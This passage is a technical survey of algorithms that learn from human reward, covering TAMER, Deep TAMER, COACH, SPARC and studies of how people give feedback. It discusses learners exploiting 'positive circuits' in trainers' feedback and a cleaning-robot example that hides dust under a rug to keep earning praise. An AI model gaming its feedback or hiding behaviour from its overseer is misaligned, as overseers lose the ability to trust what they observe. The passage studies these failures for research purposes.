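Forty people used each system for three sessions, and half of them started with SPARC. Most had little knowledge of machine learning. Only 12.5% of them taught the whole recipe with feedback and guidance, whereas 79 of the 120 sessions with SPARC succeeded. Participants also found SPARC less demanding. Those who used it first rated their workload at 8.95 on average, compared with 12.9 for those who started with feedback and guidance. Of the 40 participants, 38 preferred SPARC, often because it gave them control. Ten nevertheless thought the other robot was more natural to teach, in some cases because it made mistakes and seemed to think for itself.

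The success rate was much lower than in the original study, in which nearly everyone succeeded. Senft and colleagues point out that the earlier participants knew more about machine learning, and they observed that their own participants did not reward correct actions consistently. One of the researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked, succeeded in all five of his sessions with feedback and guidance, taking 4.5 minutes on average, compared with 36 seconds using SPARC. So the robot could be taught by feedback, but most ordinary trainers did not give the kind of feedback it needed.

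The implementation made this problem worse. Senft and colleagues used a simplified form of Q-learning that does not pass value back from later steps to earlier ones, and they acknowledge that full Q-learning would have performed better. With the simplified form, every step in the recipe needed its own praise. SPARC supplied that praise automatically, while a trainer using the slider had to remember it each time. SPARC also requires the trainer to know the right action at each step. These participants knew it because an information sheet explained how to bake the cake. Trainers who can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it would lose much of SPARC's benefit, and they are among the people for whom learning from human reward is most useful.

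### Reinforcement and communication as rival theories

The kitchen studies show that people put several kinds of message into one number, but not what people are doing when they simply praise a good action or punish a bad one. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, note that psychologists have often assumed such feedback works through the same mechanisms as rewards and punishments from the environment. On this view, a parent who gives a child a sweet for using the toilet is making toilet use a good way to get sweets. But she might instead expect the child to infer from the sweet that using the toilet is right.

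In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues call these two theories reinforcement and communication. They formalise each theory by describing the kind of learner for whom a trainer's feedback would make sense.

Under reinforcement, the learner tries to maximize the feedback itself. It replaces the reward function R with the trainer's feedback, f, and chooses the action with the highest value Q. This literal interpretation of human reward is applied to animals and children as well as machines.

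Under communication, the learner wants to find out which policy the trainer has in mind, written π*. It starts with a prior probability for each possible policy and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after seeing the history h of states, actions and feedback:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × …

Each factor after the prior is the probability that the trainer would give that feedback if π* were the policy she wanted. In any state, the learner then calculates the probability that each action is correct by adding up the probabilities of all the policies that recommend it, and takes the action with the highest total.

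The corridor from A to G shows the difference. Suppose the learner assumes that a trainer praises a correct move 90% of the time and a wrong move 10% of the time, and starts by treating left and right as equally likely to be correct in B. One press of the +1 key for going right raises the probability that right is correct from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second raises it to about 0.99. Further praise makes the learner more certain but gives it no reason to go back for more, so it cannot get trapped in a positive circuit.

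### A dog, a path and a garden

The two theories often predict the same feedback. If the task is to press one lever, praise for pressing it would suit either learner. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes them with a task in which a good teaching strategy for one learner is a poor one for the other.

A simulated dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, and the house is in the top right. The path runs up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are a garden that the dog must avoid, so the correct route is up, up, right, right.

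Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one, and counts leaving the garden as correct. A dog that treats this feedback as communication will learn the route to the house, but one that maximises reward will find a six-step lap: up, up, right, then down twice through the garden, and left to the start. Each lap brings four rewards and two punishments. From the last tile before the house, repeating the lap forever is worth about 32 with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, while entering the house earns 1 and ends the episode.

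A trainer who intended her feedback as reinforcement would have good reason to stop the dog from circling, and could easily do so. She could reward the dog only for entering the house, or reduce her praise for the earlier steps. She could also punish the dog more severely in the garden, although the scale in the experiment stopped at −1. Two full punishments would cancel the other four rewards if those averaged no more than 0.5. If she saw the dog begin to circle, she would know that her incentives were wrong and could change them. A trainer who intended her feedback as communication would have no such reason. Rewarding only the last step would be a poor way to communicate, because it would give the dog no information about the first three. Ho and colleagues therefore treat persistent positive circuits as evidence against the view that trainers intend reinforcement.

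### What the dog trainers did

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk trained what they believed were 24 different dogs. Each dog made one move, and together the dogs covered every possible move on the grid. After each move, the participant set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (1). Ho and colleagues also asked participants which combinations of feedback a dog would prefer to getting nothing, so that they could identify positive circuits using each participant's own view of what the feedback was worth.

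By this standard, 36 of the 39 people created at least one positive circuit. The six-step lap earned an average of +1.20. The average response over all moves was close to zero (−0.03), so general generosity does not explain the lap's positive score. Unlike most of the trainers in Knox and Stone's maze, people here created positive circuits while using praise and punishment about equally, because they praised correct steps that the dog could repeat.

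One possible explanation was that the scale had confused participants by mixing shocks and treats, which they saw as incentives, with scolding and praise, which they saw as messages. In a follow-up with 80 people, half gave only physical feedback, ranging from a shock to a biscuit, and half gave only verbal feedback. Positive circuits appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

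People might give different feedback when they train one dog over time than when they judge isolated moves, so in the next experiment 37 people each trained a single dog for eight simulated days. The dog's behaviour was scripted to improve whatever they did, though all of them believed it was responding to them at least a little. On the last day the dog walked the six-step lap, and participants gave it an average total of +0.67. They had reduced their rewards for the correct steps by then, but not enough to stop the lap from earning a net reward.

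In a longer version with 41 people, the dog had seven perfect days in a row before it walked the lap. The average total was now +0.19, not significantly different from zero. Participants still rewarded the steps before the last one, and Ho and colleagues argue that someone using incentives would have cut these rewards much sooner. But this result is weaker evidence for communication than the others, because people who gradually stop rewarding a well-trained dog may be doing what a competent trainer would do under either theory. They may also be judging each action relative to how well the dog usually behaves.

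Further experiments used learners that actually responded to feedback. Some maximised reward and others treated it as communication, and in one version they appeared as preschool children instead of dogs. Ho and colleagues conclude that across all their experiments people had a strong bias towards using feedback as communication.

Sarin, Ho and colleagues, in *Punishment*, found a similar pattern in how people think about punishment more generally. People expected punishments that imposed no loss on the recipient to be as effective as those that did, provided that they communicated something, and in some situations preferred them. This suggests that people don't think punishment works only by imposing a loss. The finding is about what people expect, so it doesn't show that punishment without a loss really works as well, but a trainer's expectations determine the feedback she gives.

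### Other explanations for the same feedback

The evidence against reinforcement is stronger than the evidence for any particular model of communication. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants in the first dog experiment by their patterns of feedback, only 15 closely fit the pattern of rewarding correct moves and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any move onto a path tile, even when the dog was walking away from the house. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups. Neither theory had predicted the second pattern, which Ho and colleagues call state training. A dog that took this feedback as a judgment of each move would conclude that walking away from the house was correct.

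State trainers may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. They may also have expected it to recognise that all path tiles are alike, which the formal models do not allow for. The instructions could have contributed too. They asked participants to get the dog into the house by staying on the path and out of the garden, and a trainer who rewards every path tile is following part of that literally. Few of these participants had simply misunderstood the task, since most had mentioned the house when asked to describe it beforehand.

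The wording of the instructions is also a concern in the kitchen experiment. Thomaz and colleagues told people that clicking an object let Sophie know what they were talking about, which sounds more like conversation than conditioning. Different wording might have produced less guidance. But participants used rewards to direct future actions even though the instructions called rewards feedback, so the wording can't easily explain that result.

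Ho's participants were online workers giving feedback to cartoon animals on nine tiles, a setting that Ho and colleagues acknowledge is simple. The 2015 paper does not independently support the later article, because the article's first dog experiment and its eight-day experiment report the same data. People standing next to a physical robot might behave differently, especially if it could break something. The pilot study by Eggers and colleagues showed people recordings of a real robot arm, but it did not test whether they intended their feedback as reinforcement or communication.

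Positive circuits also don't reliably show what a trainer intends. She may want her feedback to work as an incentive but not notice that her six separate responses add up to a net reward for each lap. In the first dog experiment, she never sees a full lap because a different dog makes each move. The scripted dog completes the lap only once, on the last or next-to-last day, so she has little time to correct the mistake. The experiments with responsive learners are a better test because a trainer can see the dog exploit her feedback and try to stop it.

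Even a trainer who fully understands the lap might ignore it if she thinks the dog cares only about its next treat. Ho and colleagues point out in the 2015 paper that the two theories make the same predictions when γ is low enough. Their questions about the dogs' preferences partly address this. In the first experiment, 35 of the 39 participants said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to getting nothing, so most of them did not think dogs disregard later rewards. Still, someone can believe a dog would enjoy that sequence without believing it would walk through a garden to get it.

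It is uncertain whether trainers are communicating with the learner or reinforcing it as they would a dog that responds only to immediate rewards, but this matters less to someone designing a learning algorithm than to a psychologist. In both cases, trainers choose their feedback to fit the learner's current action, so an algorithm that maximises the long-run sum of that feedback is likely to misinterpret it.

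## Feedback as a label on the action just taken

If trainers choose their feedback to fit the learner's current action, the learner may not need to add that feedback up over time. Knox and Stone (2008) based TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) on this idea and introduced it with a program that learned the falling-block game Tetris from people's feedback. The program learns to predict the number a trainer would send for each available action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It ignores what happens afterwards, which would be a serious defect in most reinforcement learning tasks.

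### Why a short-sighted learner might be enough

A program that learns checkers by ordinary reinforcement learning may receive a reward of 0 after every move until the game ends in a win or a loss. It then has to determine which moves led to that result. A person watching the game can punish a move immediately, even if it loses no pieces, because she sees that it will lead to trouble several turns later. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, use this example to argue that feedback reflects the trainer's beliefs about an action's long-term effects. A learner that also added up her future feedback would count those effects twice.

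On this view each press is a label, and the task becomes supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. Write H(s, a) for the feedback the trainer would give for action a in state s, and Ĥ(s, a) for the program's estimate of it. The estimate doesn't have to match her numbers. It only has to put the actions in each state in the same order:

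Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂).

Knox and colleagues use "value" in its everyday sense and do not claim that trainers compute a discounted sum. They offered the argument as one of six conjectures that they had not yet tested. Another is that trainers judge actions and not states alone. When they built a version of TAMER that predicted feedback from the state alone, it produced no appreciable learning. They suggest this is because a trainer teaching through states would have to rank all the states correctly, whereas one teaching through actions only has to rank the best action in each state above the others.

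They also give two technical reasons for keeping human feedback out of the reward function R. First, delayed feedback depends on earlier states and actions, while the reward in a Markov decision process depends only on the current ones. Second, a trainer's standards change, but R is fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this distinction between human feedback and reward as the central theoretical contribution of this family of methods. It nevertheless classifies TAMER as "reward replacement", because the learner maximises predicted human feedback instead of a task reward.

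TAMER can be described either as learning from labels or as reinforcement learning that takes human feedback as its reward and sets the discount factor γ to 0. Treating feedback as a label gives a reason for choosing 0. If the feedback on an action already accounts for its future consequences, the learner loses nothing by ignoring later feedback, whereas it would miss most of what matters if the feedback were an ordinary reward.

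### One pass through the algorithm

The basic version of TAMER repeats four steps for as long as it runs:

1. Read the human reward, h, that has arrived since the last time step.
2. If h is not 0, compute the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), for the action the trainer was judging.
3. Change the model so that its prediction for that action moves towards h by a fraction of the error. The fraction depends on a step size, α.
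4. Observe the new state, predict the feedback for every available action, and take the action with the highest prediction.

In the early experiments the model was linear. A list of numbers, f, described the state and action, and the prediction was the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by a learned weight. The update in step 3 was w ← w + α × error × f, where w is the list of weights. Because similar situations have similar descriptions, one press also changes the predictions for situations the trainer has never seen.

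When the trainer gives no feedback (h = 0), TAMER does not update its model, since she may have looked away or stopped because she is satisfied. A learner can instead treat silence as evidence.

In the corridor of four cells, suppose the program keeps a separate prediction for each move in each cell, starts every prediction at 0 and uses α = 0.5. The robot steps right from C into G and the trainer presses +1. The error is 1, so the prediction for that move rises to 0.5. After the next successful trip it rises to 0.75. The prediction for turning back from C is still 0, so whenever the robot reaches C it enters the goal instead of repeating the positive circuit between B and C.

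### Exploring without random moves

A learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest can settle on a poor one before it has tried the alternatives. Reinforcement learning programs therefore usually take some actions at random. Knox and Stone found in 2009 that TAMER didn't need random actions in many tasks, because a good trainer guides which actions the learner tries.

Suppose a stray press has left the prediction for going left from B at 0.3, while the prediction for going right is 0. The robot goes left and the trainer presses −1. The error is −1.3, so at α = 0.5 the prediction falls to −0.35, and the robot goes right the next time it is in B. If the trainer keeps punishing unwanted actions, the robot tries the alternatives until it reaches one she likes. Knox and Stone acknowledge that this fails when she doesn't know that a better action exists, or can't judge its value.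 In those cases the designer needs another way of choosing actions.

The argument also depends heavily on punishment, but most trainers praise more than they punish. If a trainer rewards an acceptable move before the robot has tried a better one, the robot ranks the acceptable move highest. Withholding feedback won't undo this, because silence doesn't change the model. The trainer has to punish the move she recently praised, or the robot will keep making it.

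### Which action a late press was about

In Tetris, the program placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could respond to each placement separately. In mountain car, the program acted about every 150 milliseconds, so it had taken several more actions by the time a trainer reacted.

TAMER accounts for the trainer's delay by splitting the credit for each press among recent actions. The designer assumes a probability distribution for the delay, and an action's credit is the probability that the press was about it. If a time step began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, its credit is the area under the distribution between those two times. Knox and Stone used psychological measurements of reaction time to rule out delays below 0.2 seconds. For the mountain car, they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely.

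Take a case in which each step lasts 0.15 seconds and the latest step began 0.10 seconds before the press:

| Step | Began and ended (seconds before the press) | Time inside the 0.2–0.6 window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0.10 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One earlier | 0.25 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Two earlier | 0.40 to 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 0.55 to 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Four earlier | 0.70 to 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

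Each step's credit is the time it spends inside the window divided by the window's length, 0.4, and the credits add up to 1. The program multiplies each step's description by its credit, adds the results, and treats the sum as the single example that the press labels. If the five steps were different moves with separate predictions, all at 0, a press of +1 at α = 0.5 would raise the predictions by 0, 0.0625, 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0.0625.

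This procedure assumes that each press is about one action. Knox and Stone accept that the assumption will sometimes be wrong, but they expect little harm because the procedure spreads credit over several actions. Over many presses, an action the trainer likes should keep appearing in the window, while the actions around it vary.

However, the window covers only past actions. Knox and colleagues describe a dog owner who shouts "No!" when her dog stares at a cupcake. She is objecting to what she expects the dog to do next, not to the staring, much as the trainers in the kitchen experiment rewarded objects they wanted the robot to pick up. If a robot is walking towards a cliff, TAMER attaches the trainer's punishment to the steps already taken. This may stop the robot, but only if the model also lowers its prediction for the next step. Knox and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide a press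 between past and future actions.

### Tetris and mountain car

Nine people trained the Tetris program. Five knew artificial intelligence well and four had no background in computer science. None of them learned how the program represented the board or how it used their feedback. Each practised for two runs, and the results come from the third.

The program cleared an average of 65.89 lines a game by its third game. Knox and Stone compared it with results that other groups had published:

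| Method | Lines at game 3 | Lines at peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The last two methods are forms of policy search, which tries many complete policies and keeps the ones that score best. They eventually played thousands of times better than TAMER, but had learned nothing by the time TAMER's trainers finished. The comparison slightly favors TAMER. One version of the relational learner cleared about 42 lines by its third game, but its designers rejected it because it soon forgot what it had learned. Counting games also leaves out the trainers' own practice.

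Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the program could not get any better. Knox and Stone suspect that the learning method limited the program more than the trainers did. Small, constant updates had also worked badly in other Tetris learners, and a linear model may be too simple to represent a trainer's judgement even if it can represent an excellent policy.

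Nineteen people trained the mountain car for three runs of 20 episodes each, with the first run as practice. Knox and Stone compared the results with two versions of Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns action values from the task's coded reward. They tuned one version to do well over 3 episodes and the other over 20. On average, the cars trained by people did better than the first version throughout. They did better than the second for the first five episodes and then matched it. Over the whole run, they took less total time to reach the hilltop than either version.

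The best five trainers' cars beat both versions of Sarsa, and the worst five trainers' cars did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. Since Knox and Stone picked these groups by their results, luck accounts for some of the gap between them. Tuning Sarsa took at least fifty rounds of trial runs that aren't counted in its totals, so the experiment is a fairly demanding test of TAMER's speed.

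Four of the 19 mountain car trainers had no background in computer science, and they did as well as the other 15 or slightly better. The four Tetris trainers without that background also taught the program to play. These results show that people can use the method without understanding it, but the groups are too small to show that expertise makes no difference. Knox and Stone said in 2008 that a proper comparison would need more data and tighter controls.

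### From hand-picked features to pixels

The Tetris model relied on board features that experts had already worked out, including the height of each column and the number of covered holes. In 2017 an extension called Deep TAMER replaced the linear model with a neural network that worked from screen images. It was tested on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a character, releases the ball and can add spin once. The maximum score is 270.

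Two successive screens contain 51,200 pixel values, far too many for a network to learn to interpret from a few minutes of feedback. Deep TAMER therefore trains part of its network in advance, without any feedback, to compress such screens into 100 numbers. Only a small network on top of this part has to learn from the trainer. Deep TAMER also stores every press and reuses it many times, whereas TAMER learns from each press once. Finally, TAMER compares a press with one blended prediction for all the recent actions, while Deep TAMER compares it with each action's prediction separately and weights each error by that action's credit.

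Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained a new program for 15 minutes. On average, the programs passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and had passed a professional game tester's score by the end of the 15 minutes. All nine programs at least matched their trainers, and six played better. Another nine people used the original TAMER on the same compressed images and made no progress. Two leading reinforcement learning algorithms also failed when given 15 minutes, and such algorithms had failed at Bowling even after 50 to 100 million steps.

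This is good evidence for one of TAMER's claimed benefits, that people can teach a skill they don't fully have. It is weaker evidence that trainers look ahead. Most trainers waited to see how many pins fell before they pressed a key, usually 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or the spin, so they were reporting results they had seen. Deep TAMER still worked because its designers knew how long the ball takes to roll and assumed delays of up to 4 seconds, which gives just over half the credit to actions at least 2 seconds old. When eight people used a version with the delay distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested for fast tasks, which gives such actions less than 2% of the credit, the programs did worse.

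Later researchers kept the prediction model but changed much of the rest of the method. The original Deep TAMER compares every available action, which is impossible when actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does. *CREW* (2024) describes a version with a second network that learns to propose the action with the highest predicted feedback. Fifty people used this version to train programs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists TAMER among the first papers to take an approach similar to modern RLHF, in which a model trained on human judgements guides the learner.

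### When one action is the wrong unit

The mountain car has to roll backwards to gain speed before it can get up the hill. A trainer might watch a swing of three seconds, or 20 actions, and then press once because it went well. If only actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the press receive credit, at most four do, all near the end of the swing, and the early backward movement that made it work receives none. The trainer can still teach the backward movement by praising it while it happens, but she must already know that it helps.

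Trainers can instead rate an entire run. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) tests R4, a method that learns a reward model from such ratings. In a study with eight participants, people often rated two runs differently even though the task's coded reward was similar for both. R4 performed nearly as well with human ratings as with simulated ones. Rating a whole run requires no assumption about the trainer's reaction time, but the rating doesn't identify which action made the run good or bad. This brings back the credit assignment problem that TAMER was meant to avoid.

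Sometimes the trainer reacts late because she has no reason to react sooner. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies supervisors who take over from a robot when it goes wrong. Taking over is a different signal from a key press, but it has the same timing problem. A supervisor may be distracted, or may wait to see whether the robot recovers. Small errors may become visible only once they have added up, and a supervisor who has come to trust the robot may watch it less closely. If she takes over just before the robot hits a tree, it learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on course.

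A fixed window can't cover all of these delays. Zhu and colleagues ask supervisors afterwards roughly how much error they had let build up, and use the answers to compare stretches of driving. If a tolerant supervisor took over during one stretch and a stricter one let another stretch pass, the first stretch must have contained more error. The program uses many such comparisons to learn a penalty for each action, including actions well before the takeover. This reduced crashes in simulated driving, but supervisors have to do more than press a key.

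No delay model helps if the trainer never sees the effect of an action. In 2009, Knox and Stone listed hidden behaviour and delayed results as cases that might require changes to TAMER. A cleaning robot that pushes dust under a rug will earn praise for a clean floor, and if its program predicts the trainer's praise perfectly, it will keep hiding the dust.

### A route without a destination

Treating feedback as a label on the action just taken explains why no maze robot trained at γ = 0 found a way round the blocked route. "Go up here" was correct when the trainer said it, but the robot has no record of why she said it. Unless she is still watching and can correct the robot, it keeps following the advice after the reason for it no longer applies.

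The trainer also has to supply all these labels. Deep TAMER's trainers sent roughly 1,000 signals in 15 minutes, about one a second. Generalisation reduces the work because the model can apply a label to similar situations. Trainers can also stop once the behaviour satisfies them. Knox and colleagues noticed that trainers usually accept a range of policies as good enough, and that the range may widen when they get bored. A bored trainer may therefore stop early and leave the learner with a mediocre policy.

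*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tried to make the signals easier to give. Its 50 participants, who had no training in the tasks or algorithms, rated the program continuously by moving a mouse pointer over a scale. Because the ratings were continuous, the designers could assume the same constant delay between action and rating for everyone. While a person gave ratings, a neural network learned to imitate them, and after 10 minutes it took over the rating. The programs succeeded up to 30% more often than ones that learned without human feedback. However, GUIDE doesn't treat the ratings as labels. It adds them to the task's own reward and trains a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the total, so its success is little evidence of whether the ratings were labels.

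### Rising standards

A model that imitates the trainer's ratings relies on the assumption that she rates the same behaviour the same way each time. Knox and colleagues doubted this from the start, because trainers expect more as the learner improves. Someone teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall, for example, first rewards it for approaching the wall and later only for touching the circle. The researchers therefore recommended learning methods that give more weight to recent feedback, as TAMER's small, continual updates do.

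That is only a partial solution, because trainers often raise their standards by withholding praise. Suppose a robot dog has learned to stand by the wall, with a predicted feedback of 1, and has never tried to touch it. If the trainer now stays silent, waiting for something better, TAMER makes no update and the dog keeps standing there. To change this, she has to punish the behaviour she was praising a few minutes ago. At α = 0.5, one press of −1 lowers the prediction for standing to 0, level with touching, and a second lowers it to −0.5. Deep TAMER has a further problem because it stores feedback and keeps learning from the early praise after she has changed her mind.

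Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for such changes in the ratings from the 50 GUIDE participants. They found pairs of moments, at least 100 time steps apart, in which the program did nearly the same thing but received very different ratings. The pattern was clearer in a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek than in bowling. These pairs show that people were inconsistent, but not that their standards rose, because fatigue, lapses of attention or a slip of the mouse could also produce them.

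Their remedy works for any slow change in a person's standard. They assume that the standard holds steady for about five seconds and compare the ten ratings from each such period in pairs, which gives 45 comparisons. Two ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as equal. They then train a reward model on the comparisons instead of the absolute numbers.

For the 15 participants who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, this method beat GUIDE's direct imitation of ratings in all three games. With all 50 participants, it fell slightly behind GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then combined the 50 separate reward models by vote on each comparison, and the combined model did best. Voting cancels out one person's lapses, but it also replaces each person's standard with the group's, which is a drawback if the aim is to teach a robot what one particular user wants.

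## Feedback as a judgement relative to current behaviour

A trainer whose standards rise may be consistent if she is judging improvement, but her feedback will look inconsistent if the learner is designed for one fixed label per action. For example, the robot dog's walk to the wall is an improvement only until the dog goes there every time. Feedback is **policy-dependent** if its sign or size depends on how the learner currently behaves. In TAMER's model, a rating depends only on the action and the situation, so the model is policy-independent in the terms that Zhang and colleagues use in their survey.

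MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people give policy-dependent feedback and designed an algorithm for trainers who do. The algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats each number from the trainer as the action's advantage over the learner's average behaviour in that state.

### The same step after three different histories

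The participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. A "good" dog took the shortest route around the green cells. A "bad" dog walked straight through them. An "alright" dog avoided them but began by stepping left, away from the goal. The experimenters told participants which kind of dog they had and showed them examples of the behaviour.

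Each dog then made three scripted walks, and participants rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels for shocks, scolding, praise and treats. On the third walk every dog took the "alright" route, whatever it had done before, and MacGlashan and colleagues compared the ratings for the first step of that walk.

| Condition | First two walks | Third walk | Mean rating of its first step | Median |
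|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | Alright | +9.8 | +24 |
| Steady | Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Degrading | Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 |

The improving dog got significantly higher ratings for the step than either of the others (p < 0.01 for both comparisons), whereas trainers with a fixed standard would have rated the step the same in all three conditions. Fatigue could explain earlier researchers' observation that trainers' praise fades over time, but it can't easily explain why one group praised a step that the other groups punished.

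The article does not give the number of participants, but its averages, spreads and test statistics would fit small groups of roughly 15 to 20 people. The praise for the improving dog was also only just distinguishable from zero (p < 0.05 on a one-sided test).

The ratings fit the advantage formula less well than they fit the general idea of policy dependence. A dog that always steps left is following its policy exactly, so the step has an advantage of 0. Yet participants in the steady condition punished it, at least as much as participants whose dog had got worse did. Wang (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, suggests that a trainer who sees no progress for a long time may become disappointed and start to punish. He accepts that the advantage function cannot represent real feedback perfectly.

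### An example with three actions

Suppose a learner can take three actions in a state, with action values Q of 10, 6 and 0. The state value V is the average of these, weighted by how often the learner takes each action. If it takes the worst action 80% of the time and the others 10% each, V = 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.6. The middle action's advantage, Q − V, is then 6 − 1.6 = 4.4. If the learner instead takes the best action 80% of the time and the others 10% each, V rises to 8.6 and the middle action's advantage falls to −2.6.

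| What the learner usually does | V | Advantage of best action | Of middle action | Of worst action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action, 80% | 1.6 | +8.4 | +4.4 | −1.6 |
| Middle action, 80% | 5.8 | +4.2 | +0.2 | −5.8 |
| Best action, 80% | 8.6 | +1.4 | −2.6 | −8.6 |
| Best action, always | 10 | 0 | −4 | −10 |

MacGlashan and colleagues use a similar argument to connect the advantage to techniques that professional animal trainers learn. The trainer praises the middle action while it is an improvement and criticizes it once the learner can do better. Praise for the best action decreases to zero as the learner adopts it, so the trainer can gradually stop giving feedback without having to announce that training is over. Bigger improvements also receive bigger rewards, which directs the learner to the changes that matter most.

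These numbers are contradictory labels for TAMER. Suppose that early in training it has learned to predict 8.4 for the best action and 4.4 for the middle one. It now takes the best action regularly, and the trainer's praise has shrunk to 1.4. With a step size of α = 0.5, the next press lowers the prediction for the best action from 8.4 to 4.9, and another lowers it to 3.15. The middle action now ranks highest, so the program switches to it, even though the trainer praised the best action both times.

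### Deriving the COACH update

COACH avoids this by storing a policy instead of predictions of feedback. The policy gives each action a probability, π(s, a), which depends on a list of adjustable numbers, θ. Policy-gradient methods change θ in the direction that raises the expected return, ρ, most steeply. The standard formula for that direction is

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

where d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted. It takes three steps to get from this formula to a rule for using a key press:

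1. Multiply and divide each term by π(s, a). The inner sum becomes Σₐ π(s, a) × [∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)] × Q(s, a), which is an average over the actions the learner actually takes. One action therefore provides an unbiased sample of it.
2. Replace Q(s, a) with Q(s, a) − V(s). The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and subtracting the same number for every action leaves the sum unchanged. What remains is the advantage.
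3. Put the trainer's feedback, f, in place of the advantage.

The result is

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Ordinary actor-critic algorithms do much the same thing, but they have to learn a second function, the critic, to estimate the advantage, whereas COACH gets that estimate from the trainer's feedback.

Suppose the learner that chooses the worst action 80% of the time computes its probabilities with a softmax, a standard formula that turns action scores into probabilities. If it tries the middle action and receives +4.4, then with α = 0.1 the probability of that action rises from 10% to about 18%, and that of the worst action falls from 80% to about 70%. Any positive feedback, however small, makes the chosen action more likely, and feedback of 0 changes nothing.

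COACH provably converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy might be much better. The proof relies on two conditions. The first is that the average feedback for each action equals Q(s, a) minus a number that is the same for every action in that state. Q(s, a) is the return, by the trainer's own standard, if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. The second is that the learner chooses its actions at random with the probabilities in its policy.

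No trainer can meet the condition on feedback exactly. She would need to "peer inside" the learner to see its policy, as MacGlashan and colleagues admit, so in practice she estimates the policy by watching the learner act. A trainer with one +1 key and one −1 key can also send only the sign of the advantage unless she presses repeatedly. In the first row of the table, a single press would give the best and middle actions the same +1, although their values differ by 4.

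### Late presses and long histories

For robots that act many times a second, MacGlashan and colleagues wrote Real-time COACH. It assumes that the trainer reacts a fixed number of steps, d, after the event. It also keeps an eligibility trace, e, a running record of recent actions in which older ones count for less:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), for the action taken d steps ago

θ ← θ + α f e

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older actions lose weight. At λ = 0, a press affects one action. On the robot described below, which acted every 33 milliseconds, d was 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds. For ordinary presses λ was 0.95, so an action lost half its weight in a little under half a second. A special +4 press used λ = 0.9999, which takes almost four minutes to halve an action's weight. The trainer could therefore credit either the robot's recent actions or nearly everything it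 had done in the session.

In pilot work, Wang saw that very frequent feedback could destabilise learning, which he attributes to combining eligibility traces with feedback that gives only the sign of the advantage. The three-action example suggests why. True advantages average 0 under the learner's own policy, so later feedback adds no systematic credit to earlier actions. But the signs of those advantages need not average 0. When the learner takes the best action 80% of the time, the average sign is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and a long trace passes this surplus back to earlier actions whether or not they helped.

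### Tests with simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning on an 8-by-5 grid, where the direct route to the goal crossed six forbidden cells. Simulated trainers gave feedback in three ways, and each combination of algorithm and feedback type ran 99 times.

| Feedback from the simulated trainer | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only: +5 at the goal, −1 on forbidden cells | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor at λ = 0, reasonable at λ = 0.9 |
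| Fixed labels: the same, plus +1 for each correct move | Failed because of positive circuits | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
| Advantage under the current policy | Mostly poor, with 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

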